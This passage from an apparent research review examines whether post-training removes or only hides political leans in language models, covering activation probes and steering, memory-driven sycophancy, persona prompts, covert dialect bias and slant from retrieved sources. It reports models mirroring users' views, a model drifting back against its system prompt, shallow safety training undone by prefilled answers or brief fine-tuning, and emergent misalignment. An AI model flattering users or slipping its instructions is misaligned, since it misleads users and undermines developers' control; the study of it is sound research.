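According to Lambert, recent training recipes for models that use tools often omit the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Omitting it removes one reason for a lean to persist, but training can still shift the lean only if the reward distinguishes between the two sides and the model produces the answers that developers want to reinforce. If a model gave a right-leaning answer once in 1,000 attempts and the developer sampled 16 answers to each prompt, such an answer would appear for only about 1.6% of prompts,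 so the reward could seldom strengthen it, even with no penalty (β = 0).

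## Whether training removes a political lean or only stops it from showing

A model that takes sides before post-training and gives balanced answers afterwards may have lost its lean, or it may still have one that no longer affects the answers its developers check. Testing those answers cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also examine and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

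### Removal, suppression and disconnection

A model trained on a lot of political writing develops internal patterns that differ between Republican and Democratic language. Post-training could remove these patterns. It could also suppress them, so that they can still influence the text but are too weak to matter in the usual contexts. Or it could disconnect them, so that they stay intact but the later steps of the model's computation no longer use them to choose words.

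| | Reading party from the activations | Pushing the activations toward one party | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Works no better than chance | Has no political effect on the text | Balanced in every context |
| Suppression | Works | Makes the text partisan if the push is strong enough | Balanced in the usual contexts but perhaps not in others |
| Disconnection | Works | Leaves the text balanced at any strength that keeps it readable | Balanced even when a context activates the structure |

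A model has a political lean if it tends to talk like one side without being asked. Finding partisan structure in a model does not show that it leans, because it needs information about how partisans talk to summarise a senator's speech, recognise a loaded question or write a conservative essay on request. A developer who wants a balanced assistant would like to remove the tendency and keep the information.

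Researchers could still read party from such an assistant's activations. Pushing those activations might also produce partisan text, since the assistant has to be able to write it on request. The assistant would therefore look like a model with a suppressed lean on both internal tests, and researchers could tell the two apart only by comparing their behaviour across many contexts.

Training is also unlikely to completely disconnect a useful assistant's partisan knowledge from its output. If the assistant can argue either party's case when asked, it can still use that knowledge, so training can have blocked its use only for some kinds of request.

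### Reading and changing activations

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive layers. After each layer, it has a hidden state for every token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe predicts a property such as political party from these numbers. To build one, researchers run labeled texts through the model, record the hidden states, and fit one weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label. They then test the weights on texts not used in the fitting. The weights define a direction, with Republican text further along it one way and Democratic text further the other way.

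Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three small chat models. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The probes used these activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists derive from votes in Congress. In each model, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real positions, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

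To test whether the models had only memorised the politicians' scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, while the models imitated 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions still correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

A probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers use activation steering to test whether it affects the text. While the model writes, they replace a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the change, and the remaining layers continue from the altered state. They can also ablate the direction, which means subtracting the part of h that lies along v.

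When Kim and colleagues steered their models on nine policy issues, a stronger push to the right generally produced more conservative text. The correlation between the push and the text's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. All three models had been post-trained, so post-training had not erased their partisan structure or fully stopped it from affecting what they wrote. Without steering, all three wrote text on the liberal side of the scale's midpoint. The study did not compare them with their base models, so we can't tell from it whether post-training had weakened the structure's effect on their text.

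A third tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a hidden state into parts that people may be able to interpret. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and closely rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a small number of them in varying amounts. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation and may be too narrow or wrong.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

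Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the activations of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. At layer 18, a probe using this direction had a cross-validated AUC of 0.935, meaning it would score a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly only 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the model's activations seem to contain more partisan information than its answers show.

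In *The Neutral Mask*, published the same month, Tam used this direction to compare the assistant with its base model. Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings, mostly about politics, history or science, and scored each hidden state by its position along the direction. Positive scores were Republican and negative scores were Democratic. For comparison, the average Republican tweet had scored 0.080 and the average Democratic tweet −0.086.

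The base model's scores ran from −0.500, for a prompt about the American Civil Liberties Union, to 1.253, for one about the Heritage Foundation. This range of 1.753 shrank to about 0.4 in the assistant. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07, so the narrowing was not due only to two extreme prompts.

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Five had recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or advocacy of progressive legislation. These five features were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model, but on none in the assistant.

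In the final experiment, Tam steered both models on 12 prompts, using two of the political features, three style features, and the whole partisan direction. When Tam steered hardest along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant described what the programmes are designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but causally disconnected it from the text.

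The paper's title attributes this change to RLHF, but Meta used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, without reinforcement learning. Because the comparison covers all three at once, it is impossible to tell from it which one mattered. It was plausibly SFT, since Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT set most of their models' stances.

Tam describes the assistant's text as neutral on every prompt and suggests that forced-choice formats may explain the left lean other researchers report. Open sentence completions are a reasonable test of overt bias but are less useful for detecting covert bias, which requires paired prompts.

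### What the scores and the silent features measure

Tam fitted the probe to the assistant and then applied it to the base model. The same direction may mean something different in the base model, and Tam concedes that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan without a probe fitted to that model. The assistant's narrower range shows that its states vary less along this direction, but it does not establish that the base model was more partisan.

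In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted directions separately to base and post-trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after post-training, but the direction for refusing harmful requests was not. A partisan direction could behave either way. It may stay similar, as the truth direction did, if it is mostly knowledge about the parties, but finding out requires fitting a separate probe to each model.

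The scores also measure more than politics. The assistant's text was balanced, but its average score was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet. According to Tam's breakdown, about two thirds of this average is a constant that reflects the tweets used to train the autoencoder. Most of the features' contribution comes from one feature that responds to numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most, so an assistant that often uses numbered lists gets a slightly Republican score. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn more generally in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up different concepts.

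The five political features did not activate on the 84 short prompts, but this is evidence about how the model handles such prompts, not about whether post-training disabled the features. Their feature numbers and most activating tweets match those in Tam's earlier study, which trained the autoencoder on the *assistant's* activations, so the assistant does activate these features when it processes partisan tweets.

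Part of the difference could come from formatting. Chat models usually receive a prompt wrapped in special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In the tweet study, Tam read the hidden state at the last token. *The Neutral Mask* does not specify which token the scores for the 84 prompts came from. If it was also the last token, and the assistant's prompts had chat formatting, then all the assistant's scores came from the same marker, while the base model's came from ordinary words such as "would" or "promotes".

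States at a shared marker could resemble one another for reasons unrelated to politics. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of whether text is harmful is much easier to read at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than at the words of the answer, so these markers have a special role. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) also found that template tokens are important to what distinguishes a chat model from its base model.

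This explanation would fit another of Tam's findings. Across all the prompts, the assistant used only 244 distinct features, compared with 706 in the base model. The prompt's content still made some difference, since the feature for formal style contributed most to the assistant's score on 83 prompts but not on the remaining one, a question about cooking steak. Measuring both models' features at the same token, with and without chat formatting, would show how much of the narrowing comes from post-training itself.

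### Two steering experiments with different results

The strongest evidence for disconnection is that adding the same vector to both models' hidden states changed the base model's text but left the assistant's balanced. Tam also notes that this moved both models' partisan scores by the same amount. But adding a fixed vector to a hidden state always moves its score by the same amount, so this second result is not evidence about either model.

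The single features also overlapped little with the partisan direction. At the greatest strength, pushing along the whole direction moved the score by 12.00, while pushing equally hard along a single feature moved it by between 0.44 and 1.46. Even the best-aligned feature therefore had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with the partisan direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *The Neutral Mask* reports how far pushing along the whole direction moved the scores but shows no text written under that push.

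Tam's earlier study does show such text, and it is partisan. Tam pushed the same assistant's hidden state along the whole direction, by 15% to 30% of the state's length, on 150 prompts. Given "Medicare for All would", the model praised a fairer system when pushed left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It also invented quotations from real politicians and commentators, usually ones whose politics matched the push. This should not have happened if post-training had cut the connection. We would expect weak pushes to fail and stronger or better-aimed ones to succeed if post-training had only suppressed it.

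The earlier results are uneven, however. Pushing the model to the right on the prompt "Packing the Supreme Court would be" produced a passage that called the move a power grab by Trump and then defended its constitutionality. Responses to prompts about cars and home energy hardly changed. Tam describes recurring patterns and gives examples but does not report how often the text moved in the expected direction.

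The two experiments may also have differed in format. In the earlier one, the assistant continued the sentence it was given, as a base model would. In *The Neutral Mask*, it began a fresh answer, often with a remark about the topic's complexity. This suggests that only the later experiment used chat formatting, although neither paper makes the comparison. If so, the earlier pushes worked on a model that was already outside the chat setting, where it usually gives balanced answers. The pushes still had an effect, because left and right pushes on the same prompt produced different text, but the same push might have less effect in a chat.

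Other research suggests that an attempt to shift a model's political slant can fail because of a poor choice of direction, even when the model can be steered. *IDEEA* (2026) compared ways of steering the political slant of Llama 3 8B. The best method scored 0.506, while one based on a sparse autoencoder scored 0.002, although the autoencoder method was the most effective at reducing toxic text.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best changes the text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, including the Llama 3.1 8B assistant. Steering worked better with directions closer to the simple difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. For political party, Tam found that this difference was a much poorer detector than the probe, with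 an AUC of 0.715. It might still work better for steering, but neither of Tam's studies reports trying it.

Some evidence does favour Tam's interpretation. A shift of 1.46 is almost nine times the gap between the average partisan scores of Republican and Democratic tweets. The assistant's text stayed balanced under that shift and the base model's did not, so post-training made the model more resistant, at least on the 12 prompts.

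Ablation gives a further reason to distinguish the partisan direction, which separates the parties, from whatever makes a model favour one of them. If the direction caused the lean, deleting it should have made the model's text neutral. It did for a prompt about Bernie Sanders. But with the direction deleted, the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", which leaned right, and still warned of a public health crisis if Obamacare were repealed, which leaned left. Tam suggests that the remaining lean may be spread across the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

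### Toxic text and refusals

The idea that training hides a behaviour without removing it came to political research from work on toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, write fewer insults and obscenities. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights barely changed. The parts that promote toxic words were almost identical after training, but the model activated them less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass these parts, and they could restore the toxic behaviour with a simple change.

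A follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrected part of this account by studying four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model, and about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer, although about half of those neurons moved slightly toward toxicity.

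The correction matters for politics because five silent features are a similarly small part of a model and may explain little of the change in the text, even if they stay silent for the reason Tam gives. A neutral style could result from thousands of slight adjustments, with no single connection to cut or restore. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides some related evidence. Across eight versions of Olmo 3 saved during post-training, the neurons associated with social bias stayed in nearly the same layers. This supports the view that training leaves internal structure in place, but the neurons' location does not show how strongly they affect the answers.

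Research on refusals found that training can also be superficial by mainly changing how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token. The two differed most in the first few tokens of an answer, where the trained model usually begins to refuse. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests, but to only 2% to 16% when the researchers began its answer with a few words of refusal. A trained model's protection is much weaker once its answer has begun without a refusal.

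Political neutrality might also be shallow, with training acting mainly on the first tokens of an answer. Tam's assistant opened its answer on abortion by calling it "a complex and sensitive topic", and the rest of the answer could follow from that opening. But a balanced answer has to keep presenting both sides beyond the sentence or two that completes a refusal. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Tam tested whether political training works this way. Comparing Llama's base and assistant versions token by token on political answers could settle the question.

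Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues made its effect deeper by adding examples of answers that start badly and then recover. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and found that this suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong as with DPO. If political balance turns out to depend on the opening words, developers could try similar training on answers that begin one-sidedly and then bring in the other side.

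### Fragile or robust

Tam describes the assistant's neutrality as both real and fragile, because the partisan structure is still there and could be reactivated. The steering results in *The Neutral Mask* suggest instead that the neutrality is robust. The assistant stayed balanced under pushes that made the base model partisan, and the earlier study had to push along the whole direction to overcome that balance. An ordinary user cannot do this, because it requires direct access to the model's activations.

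Changes to the text a model receives could matter more than a push along any single feature, because a long conversation, an unusual format or a hint about the user's politics changes the hidden state in many directions at once. Tam expects a model's representation of its user to build up until the answers favor one party. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but both studies used single prompts and altered the activations artificially. Neither resistance to a push along one feature nor the success of a strong artificial push shows whether the hypothesis is true.

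Further training can also undo a model's neutrality. Qi and colleagues found that a few training steps on harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to turn an almost entirely neutral model into either an advocate or an opponent of abortion. Anyone who can retrain an open model can probably change its politics too. But Bhatia and colleagues' model learned either position readily, so it did not seem to have a hidden lean toward one side.

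Retraining could still help to distinguish a suppressed lean from a removed one. Researchers could take a base model with a measured lean, train it to be balanced, and then give one copy a little left-leaning training and another the same amount of right-leaning training. If the copy trained toward the original lean changed much faster than the other, and a model that never had the lean showed no such difference, some of the original lean would probably have survived. For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence so far rules out the removal of partisan knowledge and fits suppression better than complete disconnection. It does not establish whether the assistant still has an underlying lean toward one party, because neither of Tam's studies measured a consistent lean in the base model that post-training could have removed.

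## When a suppressed lean reappears

Llama's partisan structure survived post-training, but this alone does not show that its balanced answers will give way in use. A more general argument for expecting some leans to reappear does not depend on what researchers find in a model's activations. It has three premises:

1. Training scores a model's answers in a limited set of contexts.
2. What the model learns in those contexts need not carry over to others.
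3. People use the model in contexts outside that set.

If these are true, a lean can be absent from a developer's tests and present in use.

### Objections to the argument

Training covers more contexts than it used to, because an AI grader can score almost any conversation. A company can train for balance in essays, jokes and advice, and in many languages. But a hundred political topics, ten languages, ten kinds of task and ten kinds of user make 100,000 combinations, even without varying the length of the conversation. A company can train on only a sample of these, so balance in the rest depends largely on whether what the model learned in one context carries over to another.

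Training a model to give even-handed answers can also reduce its bias on a very different kind of test. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small Alibaba model, on roughly 1,000 prompts, rewarding even-handed rhetoric and helpful answers. They then tested it with a method based on one that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model repeatedly chooses between two outcomes that affect different groups of people. From these choices, researchers estimate an exchange rate, which is the value the model implicitly places on lives in one group relative to another. Before the training, Qwen valued the lives of every non-white group below those of white people. Afterwards, its valuations of all these groups were much closer to equal. They also became more equal across political orientations, religions and public figures.

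This is good evidence that balance can generalise, because choosing between lives has little in common with writing about socialism and capitalism. But the transfer was incomplete. On a logarithmic measure of distance from equal valuation, the improvement ranged from 67% in one category to 24% in another. Balance can also vary within a single test. In OpenAI's evaluation, most of the remaining bias came from emotionally charged prompts.

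Some of the contexts that short tests leave out are ordinary. Many people use a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, argue with it for several turns or let it search the web. These contexts could matter even though most conversations are not about politics and OpenAI found very little bias in its real traffic as a whole.

The argument shows only that a lean can reappear. A lean that shows up in a test may also be absent from ordinary use. In Convovo's test, for example, models named candidates only when accessed through the API.

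A model may also show a political slant in a new context because it is agreeing with its user. Training that rewards answers people like can produce this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, even in a model that had no lean before. A suppressed lean should favour the same side whoever is asking, while sycophancy should favour the user's side.

### Who is asking

The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory ran in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, in five states with competitive Senate races. According to CITP Blog, a browser extension sent the same questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news to each of the 160 participants' own ChatGPT accounts. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers used the repeated questions to subtract that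 variation. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

The shift toward the participant's own side averaged 0.10 standard deviations. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

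A small average shift can include large individual shifts. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs, the rating went from −1.5 to 0, so memory made that answer more balanced.

Agreeableness explains this pattern better than a resurfacing left lean does, though it is not the only possible explanation. If memory had only weakened the training for balance and exposed a left lean, answers to Republicans should have moved left too, but on average they moved right. Relevance is another possible explanation. A user who has often asked ChatGPT about running a small business might get an answer that dwells on taxes simply because taxes seem relevant. The audit does not distinguish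 an attempt to please from an attempt to be relevant. A fixed lean could also exist alongside either of these, but it should then appear in the answers without memory as well.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can distinguish a political lean from a tendency to agree with the user. The researchers turned 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org into conversations with four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and ran nearly 150,000 more conversations with simulated users. A panel of AI judges recorded whether the model accepted or amplified the user's argument, which the paper calls adoption. By the end of the real debates, the models had adopted the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of radical right-wing users.

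These differences could reflect only the positions users defended, so in one set of simulated conversations, users with different politics defended the same position for different reasons. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Left-wing users were still 13.6 percentage points more likely than right-wing users to have their position adopted. Even when defending conservative positions, left-wing users succeeded 37.0% of the time and radical right-wing users 10.8%.

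Agreeableness alone cannot produce this result, because a model that was only agreeable would agree with both sides equally. The difference also remained when two users argued against each other in one conversation. In the reconstructed debates, the models preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%.

It is less clear whether the models favoured left-wing people or left-wing reasons, because the simulated users revealed their politics through the values in their arguments. The models may also have been responding to differences in the arguments' quality, although human annotators checked the generated ones for this. Debate.org's readers awarded wins much more evenly across the political groups than the models did, which suggests that quality is not the whole explanation, but those readers had political leanings of their own. The study covers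 only open models, so it does not show how strong the effect is in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Long conversations

Over five turns, the models in this study became more receptive to both sides. The adoption rate rose from 40.3% to 68.4% for progressive arguments and from 7.3% to 26.7% for conservative ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 33 to 42 percentage points, but the ratio of the progressive rate to the conservative one fell from 5.5 to 2.6. Whether the conversation strengthened the lean depends on whether one measures it by the gap or the ratio.

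*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, gun access, vaccines and free will. Another model played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. Over five turns, this user either kept asking for the assistant's opinion or argued without ever asking for it. The researchers counted it as mirroring if the assistant ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

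The median assistant mirrored its users on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued. The second median is 1.6 times the first, although the paper describes the rate as two to three times as high. Two assistants mirrored arguing users far less often, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8% of topics and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, on 24%, so a long argument does not inevitably lead to mirroring.

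Conversations with undecided users reveal more about a hidden lean, because the assistant has no side to mirror. In a sample that a judge scored turn by turn, when an undecided user repeatedly asked for an opinion, the assistant had taken a side by the fourth turn in 96% of conversations. Across all users in the sample, the verdict stayed the same from the first turn to the last in only 31.5% of conversations, and the most common change was from neutrality to agreement or disagreement. A test that stops after one answer would classify many of these assistants as neutral.

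The 96% figure does not measure how often the conversations uncovered a political lean. It includes topics such as the shape of the Earth, on which an assistant should take a side, and it does not show which side the assistants chose on the political topics. The simulated user also demanded that the assistants pick a side, which brings back some of the problems of a forced-choice test. When the researchers ran the same conversations twice, the verdicts matched only 79% of the time, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one topic.

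A preference can also return after instructions have suppressed it. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models in ten-turn conversations about personal dilemmas. It used two pairs of competing values from a psychological theory, universalism against power and self-direction against security. Without steering, all three models tended to favour universalism and self-direction. The researchers then used instructions or activation steering to push the assistant toward one value while a simulated user pushed toward the other. The value the model originally preferred prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether the assistant or the user was pushing for it.

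In another condition, both the system prompt and the user pushed a small Llama model toward power. The model moved toward power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by the seventh turn it was back on the side of universalism. This closely resembles a suppressed political lean reappearing mid-conversation, although universalism and power are not party positions. Liscio and colleagues measured values with a moderately accurate linear probe, which they trained on separate pieces of text and did not check against human judgments of the conversations. If the probe's zero point was off, the error would have favored the same side in every comparison, but it would have had less effect on the measured movement within a conversation.

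The subject of a long conversation may also affect whether a suppressed lean reappears. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far three open models moved from their usual assistant persona. The models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. If political balance is part of the usual persona, a long philosophical discussion could weaken it more than a coding session would, but these measurements did not include political bias.

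Agents that work together may talk for many turns without any person taking part. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measured conversations between models over about 20 turns and found that, from the opening turns to the last ones, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the average hedging score fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Hedges are much of what makes a political answer look balanced, so agents that discuss a policy might gradually drop them and settle on one side. It is an open question whether this happens, and whether agents tend to settle on the same side each time.

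### Assigned personas

Users and developers often ask a model to answer as someone else, such as a historian or a football coach. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 such personas and had them answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass quiz in each role. The quiz scores answers from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

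Most personas had no political label, and the answers still fell mainly in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The personas did spread the answers out, over 14% to 35% of the compass for the small models and 37% to 49% for the large ones, so a test of a model's default voice captures only a small part of the range of answers it will give.

The researchers then added the words "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every persona. The table shows how far the average answer moved for four of the models. Negative numbers are shifts toward left or libertarian positions.

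| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

In most comparisons, the right-authoritarian label had a larger effect than the left-libertarian one, probably because the models' answers were already mostly left-libertarian. The left-libertarian label unexpectedly moved three of the four small models to the right on economics, perhaps because they responded to "libertarian" in its American sense of support for free markets.

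A model that answers as a right-authoritarian when told to is following an instruction, so these large shifts are not evidence of a hidden right-wing lean. The answers from personas without a label are better evidence of a default lean that persists through role-play. But the personas are synthetic and do not represent any population. If they include more environmental campaigners than oil executives, playing them faithfully would produce left-leaning answers even if the model had no lean of its own. The measure is also sensitive to wording. Rephrasing the prompt moved Mistral 7B's average position by about 1.6 points, more than the left-libertarian label did.

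### Stated views and decisions

A model can reject a prejudice when asked about it and still make decisions consistent with it. Most research on this gap concerns race and other social groups, so it applies to political bias mostly by analogy.

Hofmann and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. They gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and compared the traits and jobs the models associated with each. The texts never mentioned race, so this method measures covert bias, whereas prompts that name a racial group measure overt bias. Bai and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) similarly found that models that passed direct tests of prejudice still linked social groups with stereotypes in word associations and in choices between people.

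Hofmann and colleagues found the strongest covert biases in models that had been through RLHF. Those were finished models, however, so the comparison could not show whether RLHF was responsible. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore carried out the preference training themselves, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and measured the model before and after. They inserted a tweet into a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is" and recorded the probability of each trait as the next word. For tweets with the same meaning in both dialects, a trait's association score is the average of

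log [ p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English) ].

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English, and a score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. When the texts in the two dialects differed in meaning, it also associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. Three methods of preference training left these covert associations largely in place, while the overt ones changed more. SFT made the model even harder to change. DPO moved the average trait score by 0.05 after SFT, compared with 0.18 when applied directly to the base model.

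These results suggest that preference training can affect what a model associates with a named group while hardly affecting how it treats someone who merely writes like a member. A simple explanation is that Barnhart and colleagues used general datasets about helpful and harmless answers, which give a model little reason to treat two dialects alike. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that ordinary preference data contain almost no political contrast. The pattern remained even when the data were translated entirely into African American English, but training on more text in one dialect does not reward a model for treating both equally.

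A political equivalent would keep a request the same and change only the signs of the writer's politics. The simulated debates of Elbouanani and colleagues come close. Users defended the same position in left-wing or right-wing terms, and the models treated them differently. The exchange-rate method of Mazeika and colleagues also covers political orientation, but it measures choices a model makes under constraint, which may not predict how it would screen job applicants or summarise complaints to a senator. The direction of an implied preference can also be surprising. One would not expect a model with left-wing stated views to value non-white lives less, as Qwen does.

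### Later fine-tuning

Many organisations fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and this can change its politics in contexts that the new data do not cover. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, toward the left or the right. They used only statements from English-language party manifestos as training data, with agreement or disagreement as the preferred answer. They tested the trained models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on statements from European voting advice applications.

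The models' views shifted in all five languages, usually by similar amounts. Training toward the right had a much larger effect than training toward the left, because the models leaned left to begin with. After training, only Llama showed a significant difference between languages, and only on the welfare state. This is further evidence that political training can carry over to new contexts, and it should encourage developers who train for balance mainly in English. The result may not hold for less closely related languages or for disputes between countries, where the language of the prompt can change which country a model favors.

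Training carried over less well from one format to another. Weeber and colleagues also asked the models to write opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation and public ownership. Almost all the models still wrote mainly left-leaning summaries, although those trained toward the right wrote the fewest. A forced-choice test alone would have overstated how far the training had changed the models' politics. This is direct evidence, in politics, that what a model learns in one context may not fully carry over to another.

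Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, not just on opinions or conversations, can change whose arguments a model adopts. Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on political articles from Wikipedia and, separately, on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. They then repeated the simulated debates. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost zero with Grokipedia.

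Even training without political content might bring back a suppressed lean. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This result makes it plausible that narrow training could also disturb a model's political balance, but the experiment did not measure political bias.

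None of these experiments shows an old lean returning. Training on manifestos and encyclopedias moved the models in the direction of the new data, which would be expected whether or not post-training had left a hidden lean. Better evidence would be a balanced model that drifted back toward its base model's lean after fine-tuning on politically neutral data.

### Slant from retrieved sources

When a chatbot searches the web, a slanted answer may come from the pages it finds rather than from its weights. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions related to 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, with rates ranging from 29.2%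 for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named one of these sites and no other source.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard notes that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A search tool with no political preference would also find more of their articles, so the gap alone does not show a left lean in the models. The prompts were built around these sites, so the audit does not show how often they appear in answers to election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because its paid browser extension displays source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

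Other reports from the same campaign show that sources can slant either way. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT picked up such sites in its answers while Google's products avoided promoting them. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The Ballot Brief is an AI-built election guide run by one man, whom Werdmuller calls right-wing. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

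Slant from retrieved sources can change within days, as new sites appear, without any change to the model. Training a model to be balanced would not make its sources balanced, although it could teach the model to state who runs them. Researchers can separate slant in the sources from slant in the model by asking the same question with search turned off, or by giving the model equally partisan articles from both sides and comparing how it uses them. If the model repeats both sides' claims in the same way, the problem is in its sources, but if it warns readers about only one side's articles, the unequal treatment comes from the model.

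## What system prompts can and cannot correct

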